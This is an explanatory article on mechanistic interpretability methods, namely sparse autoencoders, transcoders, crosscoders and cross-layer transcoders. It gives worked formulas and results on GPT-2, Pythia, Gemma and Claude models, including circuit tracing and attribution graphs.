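# Transcoders and crosscoders between activation features and weight mechanisms

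## Features, layer functions and weight mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying what happens inside it. For each input, the network computes intermediate results, called activations, using weights that were set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Some researchers describe what the network represents by splitting its activations into features, which are directions that each seem to stand for one concept. Others split the weights into the parts that do the computing. Transcoders, and the crosscoders that resemble them, don't fit neatly into either approach, because they learn a substitute for part of the network's calculation, and this substitute has its own weights.

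### The transformer block

The networks in question are mostly transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, the list has 768 entries. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, twelve of them in GPT-2 small, and each block updates it twice. First an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens. Then an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the two updates are

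$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expand this total at any depth into the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. This lets researchers ask how much of a late layer's input came from a particular earlier layer.

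The MLP layer itself consists of a weight matrix, a nonlinearity and a second weight matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

In GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the 768 incoming numbers into 3,072, one for each of the layer's neurons. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each of the 3,072 separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. $W_{\text{out}}$ then brings the result back to 768 numbers. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix.

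The same formula, written neuron by neuron, is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i w^{\text{out}}_i\,\sigma(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Neuron $i$ has one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, which determines when it fires, and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which it then adds to the residual stream.

### Why neurons disappointed

The last formula splits each layer into 3,072 parts, each with a trigger and an effect, which looks like a ready-made explanation of the network. For a while researchers studied neurons individually, with some encouraging results. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2015 and 2016 on an older kind of language network, in which individual neurons tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

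Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is therefore accurate but not very useful. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) say that such an account is needlessly long and that its units are polysemantic.

Polysemanticity is usually explained by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, suppose a network stores two features in a single number, and the two rarely occur together. If the first feature pushes the number up and the second pushes it down, a positive value almost always means the first is present and a negative value the second. One ReLU applied to the number and another applied to its negative can then recover both features. This scheme depends on sparsity,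 because it fails only when both features occur at once, and on the nonlinearity of the readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the two features grow rarer, the error of the ReLU readout approaches zero, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half the variation in each feature unexplained. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles.

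Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that a network could keep all its features at right angles to one another and still have polysemantic neurons if the feature directions were not aligned with the neuron axes. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite a case in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. On either account, individual neurons are the wrong units for identifying single concepts.

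### Three things to decompose

One response is to decompose the activations. If meaning lies in overlapping directions, the method must allow for more directions than the space has dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. An SAE is a small separate network that takes an activation vector from one place in the model and is trained to reconstruct it using only a few units from a long learned dictionary. Each unit, or latent, has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give an imagined example in which an SAE splits the activation on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into directions for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports. The word "latent" is deliberately cautious, because it takes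 separate evidence to show that a latent matches a feature the network really uses.

A second response is to decompose what a layer does, its function from input to output. This is the job of a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active layer that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. The idea had already circulated under the names "predicting future activations" and "MLP stretchers" before Dunefsky and colleagues worked it out in detail. Side by side, the two methods look like this:

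| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | an activation vector $x$ | the MLP layer's input $x$ |
| Latents | $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$ | $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$ |
| Output | $\mathrm{SAE}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$ | $\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$ |
| Training loss | $\lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ | $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ |

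The first term of each loss measures error. The second sums the latents' activations to discourage many latents from being active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, known as L0, but it changes in discrete steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They therefore use the sum instead.

The two columns differ only in the target, which is $x$ in one and $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ in the other. This difference changes what a good score means. An SAE trained on the MLP layer's output only has to reconstruct that output from a sparse code, so even a perfect SAE could reveal nothing about how the layer computed it. A transcoder for the same layer receives only the layer's input and has to compute the output, so its encoder vectors describe directions in the layer's input and its decoder vectors directions in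 the output.

The third option is to decompose the weights. Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues developed, writes a network's weights as a sum of parts, so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this method to a small language model. In that version, each part is a subcomponent, a rank-one piece (one column vector times one row vector) of a single weight matrix.

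Shi and colleagues classify the methods by the question each one is used to answer. SAEs are used to find a coordinate system in which activations are sparse, transcoders to test whether an interpretable surrogate can replace the computation, and parameter decomposition to identify which parts of the weights take part in which computations. The classification is fair, but it obscures how much transcoders have in common with the other two methods. A transcoder shares its architecture and most of its training loss with an SAE, but it is meant to account for computation, as parameter decomposition is.

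### Two objects called crosscoders

The word "crosscoder" covers methods on both sides of this line. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the idea in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* to deal with features that repeat across layers. Once a layer writes a feature into the residual stream, the feature can stay there for many layers, and a separate SAE at each layer will find it again. In the paper's illustration, a network combines two features into a third, and the per-layer SAEs use thirteen latents when three would be enough.

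A crosscoder avoids this with one set of latents for several layers. In the basic form, each latent reads from every layer and helps to reconstruct every layer:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\,l} = W^{l}_{\text{dec}}\,z + b^{l}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $a^l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $\hat a^{\,l}$ is its reconstruction. With only one layer in the sum, this is an SAE. Lindsey and colleagues call the multi-layer version the acausal crosscoder. The name fits because the activation at layer 15 can affect whether a latent fires, and that latent then contributes to the reconstruction of layer 3, although information in the real network never flows from a later layer to an earlier one. An acausal crosscoder also can't replace the layers it covers, because it needs their activations as input.

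A crosscoder can reveal structure that layers share in their representations. On an 18-layer model, an acausal crosscoder reached a lower loss than eighteen separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, though at large budgets it needed about twice as much computing power as the SAEs to match a given loss. The decoder direction of a single latent also tended to drift from layer to layer, so a feature that was the "same" in the sense of firing on the same text did not keep the same direction.

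A causal crosscoder reads activations at one layer and predicts later ones. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes causal crosscoders as a generalisation of transcoders, in contrast to acausal crosscoders, which predict the same layers they take as input. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish weakly causal from strictly causal crosscoders. A weakly causal crosscoder reconstructs the layer it reads, as an SAE does, and also predicts all later layers. A strictly causal crosscoder, also known as a cross-layer transcoder, reads the residual stream and predicts only MLP outputs, from that layer onward. If it predicts only the first of those outputs, it is an ordinary transcoder.

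A single dictionary can also combine an SAE objective with a transcoder objective. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues let latents read only the residual stream just before an MLP layer, but trained them to reconstruct both that stream and the layer's output. The latents fell into three clear groups, with decoder vectors that were large before the layer, after it, or in both places. The output-only group looked like features that the layer had newly computed. The name of such a dictionary therefore doesn't indicate which objective produced a given latent.

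The literature does not always flag the difference. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders in one scheme, in which an encoder maps the representation it reads to sparse latents and a decoder maps the latents to the representation it predicts. The scheme is useful for seeing what the three have in common, but its crosscoder reads and reconstructs the same set of sources, which makes it the acausal kind. Results about crosscoders as representations may not hold for crosscoders used as stand-ins for computation.

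### A transcoder is a new network

A transcoder is a separate network that substitutes for an MLP layer, and it can be much larger than the layer itself. The MLP layer in GPT-2 small has two matrices, each of 768 by 3,072, for a total of 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 weights. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, or 24,576 latents for this model. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 768 numbers, so the transcoder has 2 × 768 × 24,576 = 37,748,736 weights, eight times as many as the layer. (Both figures leave out the offsets, which are comparatively few.) Transcoders for all twelve layers would have about 453 million weights, while the whole model has roughly 120 million.

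A transcoder can be larger than the layer it replaces and still be easier to follow, because few of its latents are active at a time. In one transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues trained for a layer of Pythia-410M, an average of about 44 of the 32,768 latents fired on each token.

Even a transcoder with exactly 4.7 million weights would be a different network, because its weights come from a training process that compares outputs and doesn't use $W_{\text{in}}$ or $W_{\text{out}}$. Matching outputs is little evidence of matching weights, since in any layer that uses ReLU, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and its offset, halve its outgoing weights, and get the same function. Braun and colleagues make the general point that matching a network's behaviour is a weaker achievement than matching its parameters. A transcoder matches behaviour only approximately, on the kind of text it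 was trained on.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that each step, from neurons to SAEs and transcoders and then to crosscoders, moves further from the literal model. They find it plausible that the added clarity will be worth this, especially if the analysis adds the leftover error back in so that the simplified model's activations match the original's at every layer. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that because the substitute has a different functional form, explanations based on it are hard to connect to the network's actual parameters. They say this makes it hard to know which weights to edit for a desired change, or how the network will behave on unfamiliar data.

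### Four questions for any method

Whether a given method belongs with features or with weights depends on several things that the labels run together. Four questions separate them.

1. What is the method trained to reproduce? The target could be activations, one layer's output, the whole network's final output or the weights themselves, and success on one of these does not guarantee success on another.
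2. Are its parts new weights or pieces of the old ones?
3. Does removing a part match a possible edit of the original weights? Researchers test most explanations by ablation: they take a part away and see what changes. The result bears most directly on the original network if someone could make the same change there by altering $W_{\text{in}}$ or $W_{\text{out}}$.
4. Do the parts sum to the original weights? If they fall short, something that the network does may lie in the remainder.

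Neurons are a good test case because they require no extra training and together reproduce the layer exactly. Each neuron corresponds to a row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and anyone with access to the weights can delete it by setting that row and column to zero. Together, these rows and columns make up the two full matrices. Neurons therefore do as well on these questions as any decomposition could, even though they are the polysemantic units that led researchers to look for alternatives. This is possible because the questions measure how closely a description matches the network, not whether a person can understand it.

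## Transcoders in GPT-2: circuits read from dictionary weights

Neurons match the network exactly but are hard to interpret, which is a problem when researchers trace a circuit, the small part of a network's computation responsible for one behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted circuits made of interpretable latents, with connections they could calculate from weights instead of measuring them again on every input. The claim that transcoders capture computation as well as representation comes largely from this work.

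### Why SAE latents stop at the MLP layer

In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, one SAE describes the residual stream before an MLP layer and another describes it afterwards. A researcher finds a sentence in which a latent for Polish surnames, before the layer, helps to activate a latent after it. A measurement on that one sentence can't show whether English surnames would activate the later latent just as well, or whether the Polish-surname latent fires in other sentences where the later one doesn't.

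The usual way to measure such an influence is to multiply the earlier latent's activation $z$ by the gradient, the rate at which the later latent's activation $z'$ changes as $z$ changes. If $y$ is the MLP layer's output, the chain rule gives

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

The last factor is a problem because it depends on which neurons are active. Take a single ReLU neuron whose total input rises by 1 whenever $z$ rises by 1. If the rest of the sentence puts that total at 3, the neuron passes the change on in full. At −3, it outputs zero before and after the change, so the gradient is zero. An SAE latent typically involves many of the layer's neurons, each with its own threshold, so the gradient describes the layer's behaviour only near one input. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general number, but that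 number doesn't show how much the connection mattered in any particular sentence.

### One factor that varies and one that stays fixed

A transcoder applies its nonlinearity within each latent, between the encoder vector and the activation. The path from one latent's activation to the next latent's encoder involves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.

To see this, replace an early MLP layer with its transcoder. The layer now adds $\sum_i z_i d_i$ to the residual stream (plus a constant offset), where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. A latent $j$ in a later transcoder takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector $e_j$. Since a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, latent $i$ contributes

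$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{input-dependent}}\;\underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{input-invariant}}$$

to the quantity that determines whether latent $j$ fires. The first factor changes with the text. The second is the same for every text, and anyone who has the two transcoders can calculate it without running the model.

Here is an invented case with a residual stream of three numbers. Early latents A and B have decoder vectors $(2, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$. A later latent C has the encoder vector $(1, 2, -1)$ and an offset of −2. The fixed connection from A to C is $2 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 1$, and the one from B to C is $0 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 + (-1) \times (-1) = 3$. If nothing else is in the stream, three inputs might go as follows:

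| | Activation of A | Activation of B | A's contribution | B's contribution | Sum with offset | Activation of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second input | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Third input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

B has the stronger connection to C, but on the first input A is wholly responsible for C's activation because B is inactive. On the third input, A pushes C toward firing, but C still doesn't fire. The fixed factor therefore measures how far C's total would move if A or B were active, but doesn't predict whether C will fire.

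A similar calculation connects latents to words. The dot product of a latent's encoder vector with the starting vector of each token in the vocabulary shows which tokens would activate the latent directly. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list of scores a de-embedding. For one latent in GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames. The technique is less informative when a latent responds to a combination of words. *Circuit Insights* (2025) presents a tool that interprets transcoder latents from their weights alone, but acknowledges that the tool captures context-dependent latents poorly.

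### Paths through attention heads

Many connections run between different positions in the text, and these must pass through attention layers. Each attention layer contains several heads. A head at token $t$ looks back at each earlier token $s$, multiplies that token's vector by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, scales the result by an attention score $a_{ts}$ and adds it to the stream at $t$. Leaving out the rescaling steps, the contribution of latent $i$ at token $s$ to latent $j$ at token $t$ is

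$$a_{ts}\; z_i(x_s)\;\big((W_{OV}\,d_i)\cdot e_j\big).$$

The last factor is again fixed, and it now includes $W_{OV}$, one of GPT-2's own matrices. The attention score depends on the input, and Dunefsky and colleagues take it as given, so their circuits can show what a head carried from one word to another but not why the head attended to the source word. They also treat the rescaling steps as constants.

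To build a circuit, the method starts from one latent on one input, ranks every earlier contribution to it, and keeps the few largest. It then ranks the contributions to each of those and keeps only the strongest paths. After several rounds, it merges the remaining paths into a graph.

Dunefsky and colleagues tried this blind on nine randomly chosen latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, whose layers run from 0 to 11. They could see de-embeddings and connection strengths, but not the text on which a latent fired. Latent 355 fired strongly on token 37 of a hidden passage. The circuit led back to layer-0 latents for semicolons at that token, to a latent for years at the token before it, and to an opening parenthesis at token 31. Another path passed, at token 35, through a layer-6 latent whose strongest fixed connections came from two layer-0 latents, one for Eastern European surnames and one for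 English surnames. The researchers guessed that latent 355 detects semicolons between academic citations. When they then looked at the passage, it contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

The analysis is impressive, although de-embeddings of layer-0 latents reveal much of the hidden text, so the researchers barred themselves from using layer-0 activations in six of the studies.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

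Reading circuits from transcoder weights would be of little use if transcoders approximated MLP layers poorly or had latents that people couldn't interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on one layer each of GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters) and two Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion). The SAEs reconstructed the MLP layer's output. For each dictionary, the researchers counted the latents active per token, then replaced the MLP layer's output with the dictionary's and measured how well the model predicted the next token, over 3.2 million tokens of web text. At a given sparsity, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap appeared to widen in the larger models.

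This comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, which may have made the SAEs perform worse. The test is also not very sensitive, because in all three models, replacing the layer's output with its average raised the loss by only about 0.1 or less, against a total loss of more than 3. The other layers evidently compensate for most of the damage, so a small rise in loss is weak evidence that a substitute has captured what the layer does.

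To compare interpretability, they drew 50 latents at random from a Pythia-410M transcoder and 50 from an SAE of similar sparsity, shuffled them, and judged each one from the passages that activated it most. 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents showed a clear pattern, which is no real difference in a sample this small. But 16 of the interpretable SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder latents.

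### The greater-than circuit

The most detailed test was on a behaviour that other researchers had already traced. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at the next two digits. A sensible answer is above 32. They scored the model by its probability difference,

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y,$$

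where $YY$ is the starting year's last two digits and $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to year $y$. The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences.

To find the responsible components, Hanna and colleagues fed selected parts of the network a version of the sentence in which the starting year ended in 01. MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 1 of attention layer 9 mattered most for the final answer. The attention heads brought the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP layers raised the probability of later years. No single neuron in MLP layer 10 could make the comparison, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of effects on the output, while the correct pattern changes with the starting year. The ten most important neurons together approximated the comparison.

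A transcoder latent is under the same restriction, because it scales one fixed decoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to know whether fewer latents than neurons would be enough. They ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked out the latents in layer 10 whose activations varied most. These latents fired for starting years in a certain range and raised the probability of the years that followed. The researchers traced these latents back through head 1 of layer 9 to layer-0 latents for two-digit numbers. The fixed connections alone also led to such latents, which surprised them because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

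They then kept only the $k$ most variable latents, or the $k$ most variable neurons, and set the rest of the layer to zero. Below 24 units, the latents gave a higher probability difference than the same number of neurons, and a handful of latents recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th latent, number 5315, sharply reduced the probability difference. This latent raised all years by about the same amount, so it did not help distinguish valid years from invalid ones. Performance improved when the researchers removed it, but the transcoder never quite matched the original layer.

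This is decent evidence that the latents give a shorter account of the task, but the margin is harder to judge. All the scores lay between roughly 0.65 and 0.85, even with MLP layer 10 removed, because the rest of the network can do much of the task alone. Choosing neurons by how much they vary may also have disadvantaged the neurons, since Hanna and colleagues had ranked them by their effect on the answer.

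A later replication suggests that the explanation depends on which transcoder is used. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies a cross-layer transcoder to the same task in the same model. This method found relevant latents without the original study's laborious experiments, but some looked more like entries in a lookup table than like comparisons. One affected the answer only when the starting year was between 06 and 14, and another only when it was 11. Several latents, including one that favoured even years after odd ones, did not resemble anything that Hanna and colleagues had found. Goodfire's researchers selected the latents using a single prompt and note that pooling several might have produced a cleaner circuit.

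### Automated scores and the skip transcoder

Judging 100 latents by hand says little about dictionaries with tens of thousands. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, handed the job to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. It read 40 passages that activated a latent, wrote an explanation, and then had to use that explanation on fresh passages. In the detection test it judged whether a passage activated the latent, and in the fuzzing test whether the highlighted words were the ones that did so. Guessing would score about 50% on either test. The researchers scored roughly 500 latents per dictionary, with 32 latents active at a time in the dictionaries below:

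| Model | Dictionary | Fuzzing | Detection | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 77.2% | 71.7% | 1.50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.53% |

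Paulo and colleagues found that transcoders beat SAEs on interpretability by a much clearer margin than in the blind comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues. Dunefsky and colleagues used an SAE trained on the MLP layer's input, which is also a transcoder's input, while Paulo and colleagues trained theirs on the layer's output. Some of the advantage Paulo and colleagues found may therefore come from the input being easier to describe than the output.

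The plain transcoder did worse than the SAE on loss, however, and Paulo and colleagues trace the difficulty to rank. As long as the same neurons stay active, a ReLU MLP layer acts as a linear map, and this map can move its output in a great many independent directions. A transcoder with 32 active latents can move its output in at most 32. Their remedy, the skip transcoder, adds a direct route from input to output:

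$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero, which fixes the sparsity without a penalty term. The new term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, is an ordinary linear map that applies to every input. Together with the offset $b_2$, it forms an affine map that can approximate the simple bulk of the layer's function, so the latents only need to model the rest.

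In layer 4 of Pythia-160M, adding the skip connection to the transcoder roughly halved the unexplained variance in the layer's output, from 25.7% to 12.6%. The skip transcoder also had a lower loss than the SAE in every model, with no fall in the latents' interpretability scores. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend replacing SAEs on MLP outputs with transcoders, preferably with the skip connection.

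The interpretability scores cover only the latents, though. In a model with 768 dimensions, $W_{\text{skip}}$ has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights that are active on every token, and Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting them to future work. The connections between latents remain fixed, because an earlier latent's effect on a later one through the skip route is still its activation times a constant, $(W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i)\cdot e_j$. Paulo and colleagues expect skip transcoders to be better for tracing circuits, but they ran no circuit experiments.

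### Weights of the substitute

The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is appealing because it holds for all inputs, but it describes two transcoders. It doesn't include GPT-2's own MLP matrices, and a second training run could produce different latents with different connections. Some connections may never matter on any text, since a dictionary of 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions is bound to contain many pairs with a nonzero dot product whose latents never fire together. Latent 5315 shows how hard it can be to translate a change in the transcoder into a change in GPT-2. Deleting it improved the transcoder's performance on the greater-than task, but the deletion corresponds to no obvious edit to $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, and the original layer had performed better than the transcoder before the deletion. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, later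 found that only latents closely aligned with individual neurons correspond stably to anything in the original layer.

The fidelity test compares only outputs, so it can't show whether these connections match steps in GPT-2's computation. Errors also add up when transcoders replace several layers at once. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all twelve MLP layers of GPT-2 small with transcoders, the loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, a much larger increase than in any single-layer test.

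## Cross-layer transcoders and a two-step Boolean circuit

Using a separate transcoder for each layer also makes circuits longer than necessary, because each layer may use a latent to amplify the same information. In an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found that the circuit for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step path in which every latent represented Copenhagen. They introduced the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens circuits considerably, but it can also hide steps that the network takes.

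### One encoder and many decoders

If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the CLT's latents at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big).$$

JumpReLU keeps any value above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ then adds up contributions from the latents at this layer and all earlier ones:

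$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The sum for layer 3, for example, has three terms, one each from the latents that read at layers 1, 2 and 3. A per-layer transcoder has only the layer 3 term.

All the layers share one loss, so training rewards an early latent for reducing the error at a much later layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\big\lVert \hat y^{\,\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert d^{\,\ell}_i\rVert\,a^{\ell}_i\big).$$

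Here $d^{\,\ell}_i$ is the concatenation of all of latent $i$'s decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. Because tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1, the second sum is roughly a count of active latents.

The extra decoders add many parameters. Goodfire's CLT for GPT-2 small has 49,152 latents at each of twelve layers, and its encoders need about 453 million weights. Its decoders, one for each of the 78 pairs of a reading layer and a writing layer, need about 2.9 billion more.

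### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues tested how much of the 18-layer model a CLT had captured by replacing every MLP layer with the CLT's reconstruction and letting the attention layers run as usual. With their largest CLT, which had 10 million latents, this replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

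Given the original model's activations, the CLT had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 latents active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a CLT with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7% with 235 active. Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59% for its GPT-2 small CLT, with 79 active latents. An error of 11.5% can still lead to disagreement on half the prompts because errors add up across layers, and the CLT was not trained on inputs containing these errors.

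A substitute that disagrees this often is a poor basis for explaining one particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. Like Dunefsky and colleagues, they fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the original model's values for that prompt. At every layer and token, they also add a constant vector equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. All activations and outputs then match the original exactly, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't show that the CLT reaches the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

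### Attribution graphs

With attention and rescaling fixed, the influence of one latent on another is again an activation times a constant. For a source latent $s$ and a later target $t$ it is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route from the source's decoders to the target's encoder, including routes through attention heads. An attribution graph draws these influences as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. The arrows into a latent sum to the value that JumpReLU compares with its threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers prune the graph. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

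*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", latents for Texas became active, followed by latents that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contained paths directly from Dallas to Austin. These graphs are interesting largely because of intermediate steps like Texas, which bear on whether a model worked something out or had memorised it.

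Error terms feed into latents but have no incoming arrows, so tracing stops at them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request written in scrambled capital letters, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source.

The replacement score measures how much of a graph avoids this problem by calculating the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt rather than from error terms. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the CLT scored 0.61 and per-layer transcoders scored 0.37. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found that CLTs generally scored higher on GPT-2 small than per-layer transcoders with about the same number of parameters. However, the score does not test whether the steps in the graph are correct. A path that skips a step has fewer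 places for errors to enter, so skipping one could even raise the score.

Ameisen and colleagues recognised this risk. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT, which merged the chain of Copenhagen latents into latents at layer 1. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and latents for the city and the country then reinforced each other through several layers. The CLT's graph shows none of this. If this interaction also occurs in the original model, they write, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

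### Fixed weights and interference

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. For a description that holds on every prompt, Ameisen and colleagues turn to the input-invariant factor, which they call a virtual weight. For two CLT latents it is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t,$$

the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of everything the source writes before the target reads. With one decoder, this reduces to the $d_i \cdot e_j$ of a per-layer transcoder.

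Many of these weights are meaningless because they connect latents that never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the latents most strongly connected to one that promotes the names of games, many had no clear link to games. In a sample of 1,000 latents and about 150 million tokens, they found that a significant share of even the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, connected latents that never fired together.

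One way to filter out interference is to weight each connection by how the two latents behave on real text:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

The fraction is the average activation of the source $i$, weighted by how strongly the target $j$ is active. If the two never fire together, the fraction is zero and the connection disappears. For the games latent, this produced a much more sensible list. But the ranking now depends heavily on the text as well as the weights. A connection with a virtual weight of 0.1 and a fraction of 40 scores 4, while one with a weight of 2 and a fraction of 1 scores 2. The filter also handles inhibition badly, because when one latent reliably keeps another from firing, the two never fire together and the filter erases the connection.

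Interference is less of a problem on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most of the virtual weights among latents active on two-digit addition. For example, a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into latents for sums ending in 5.

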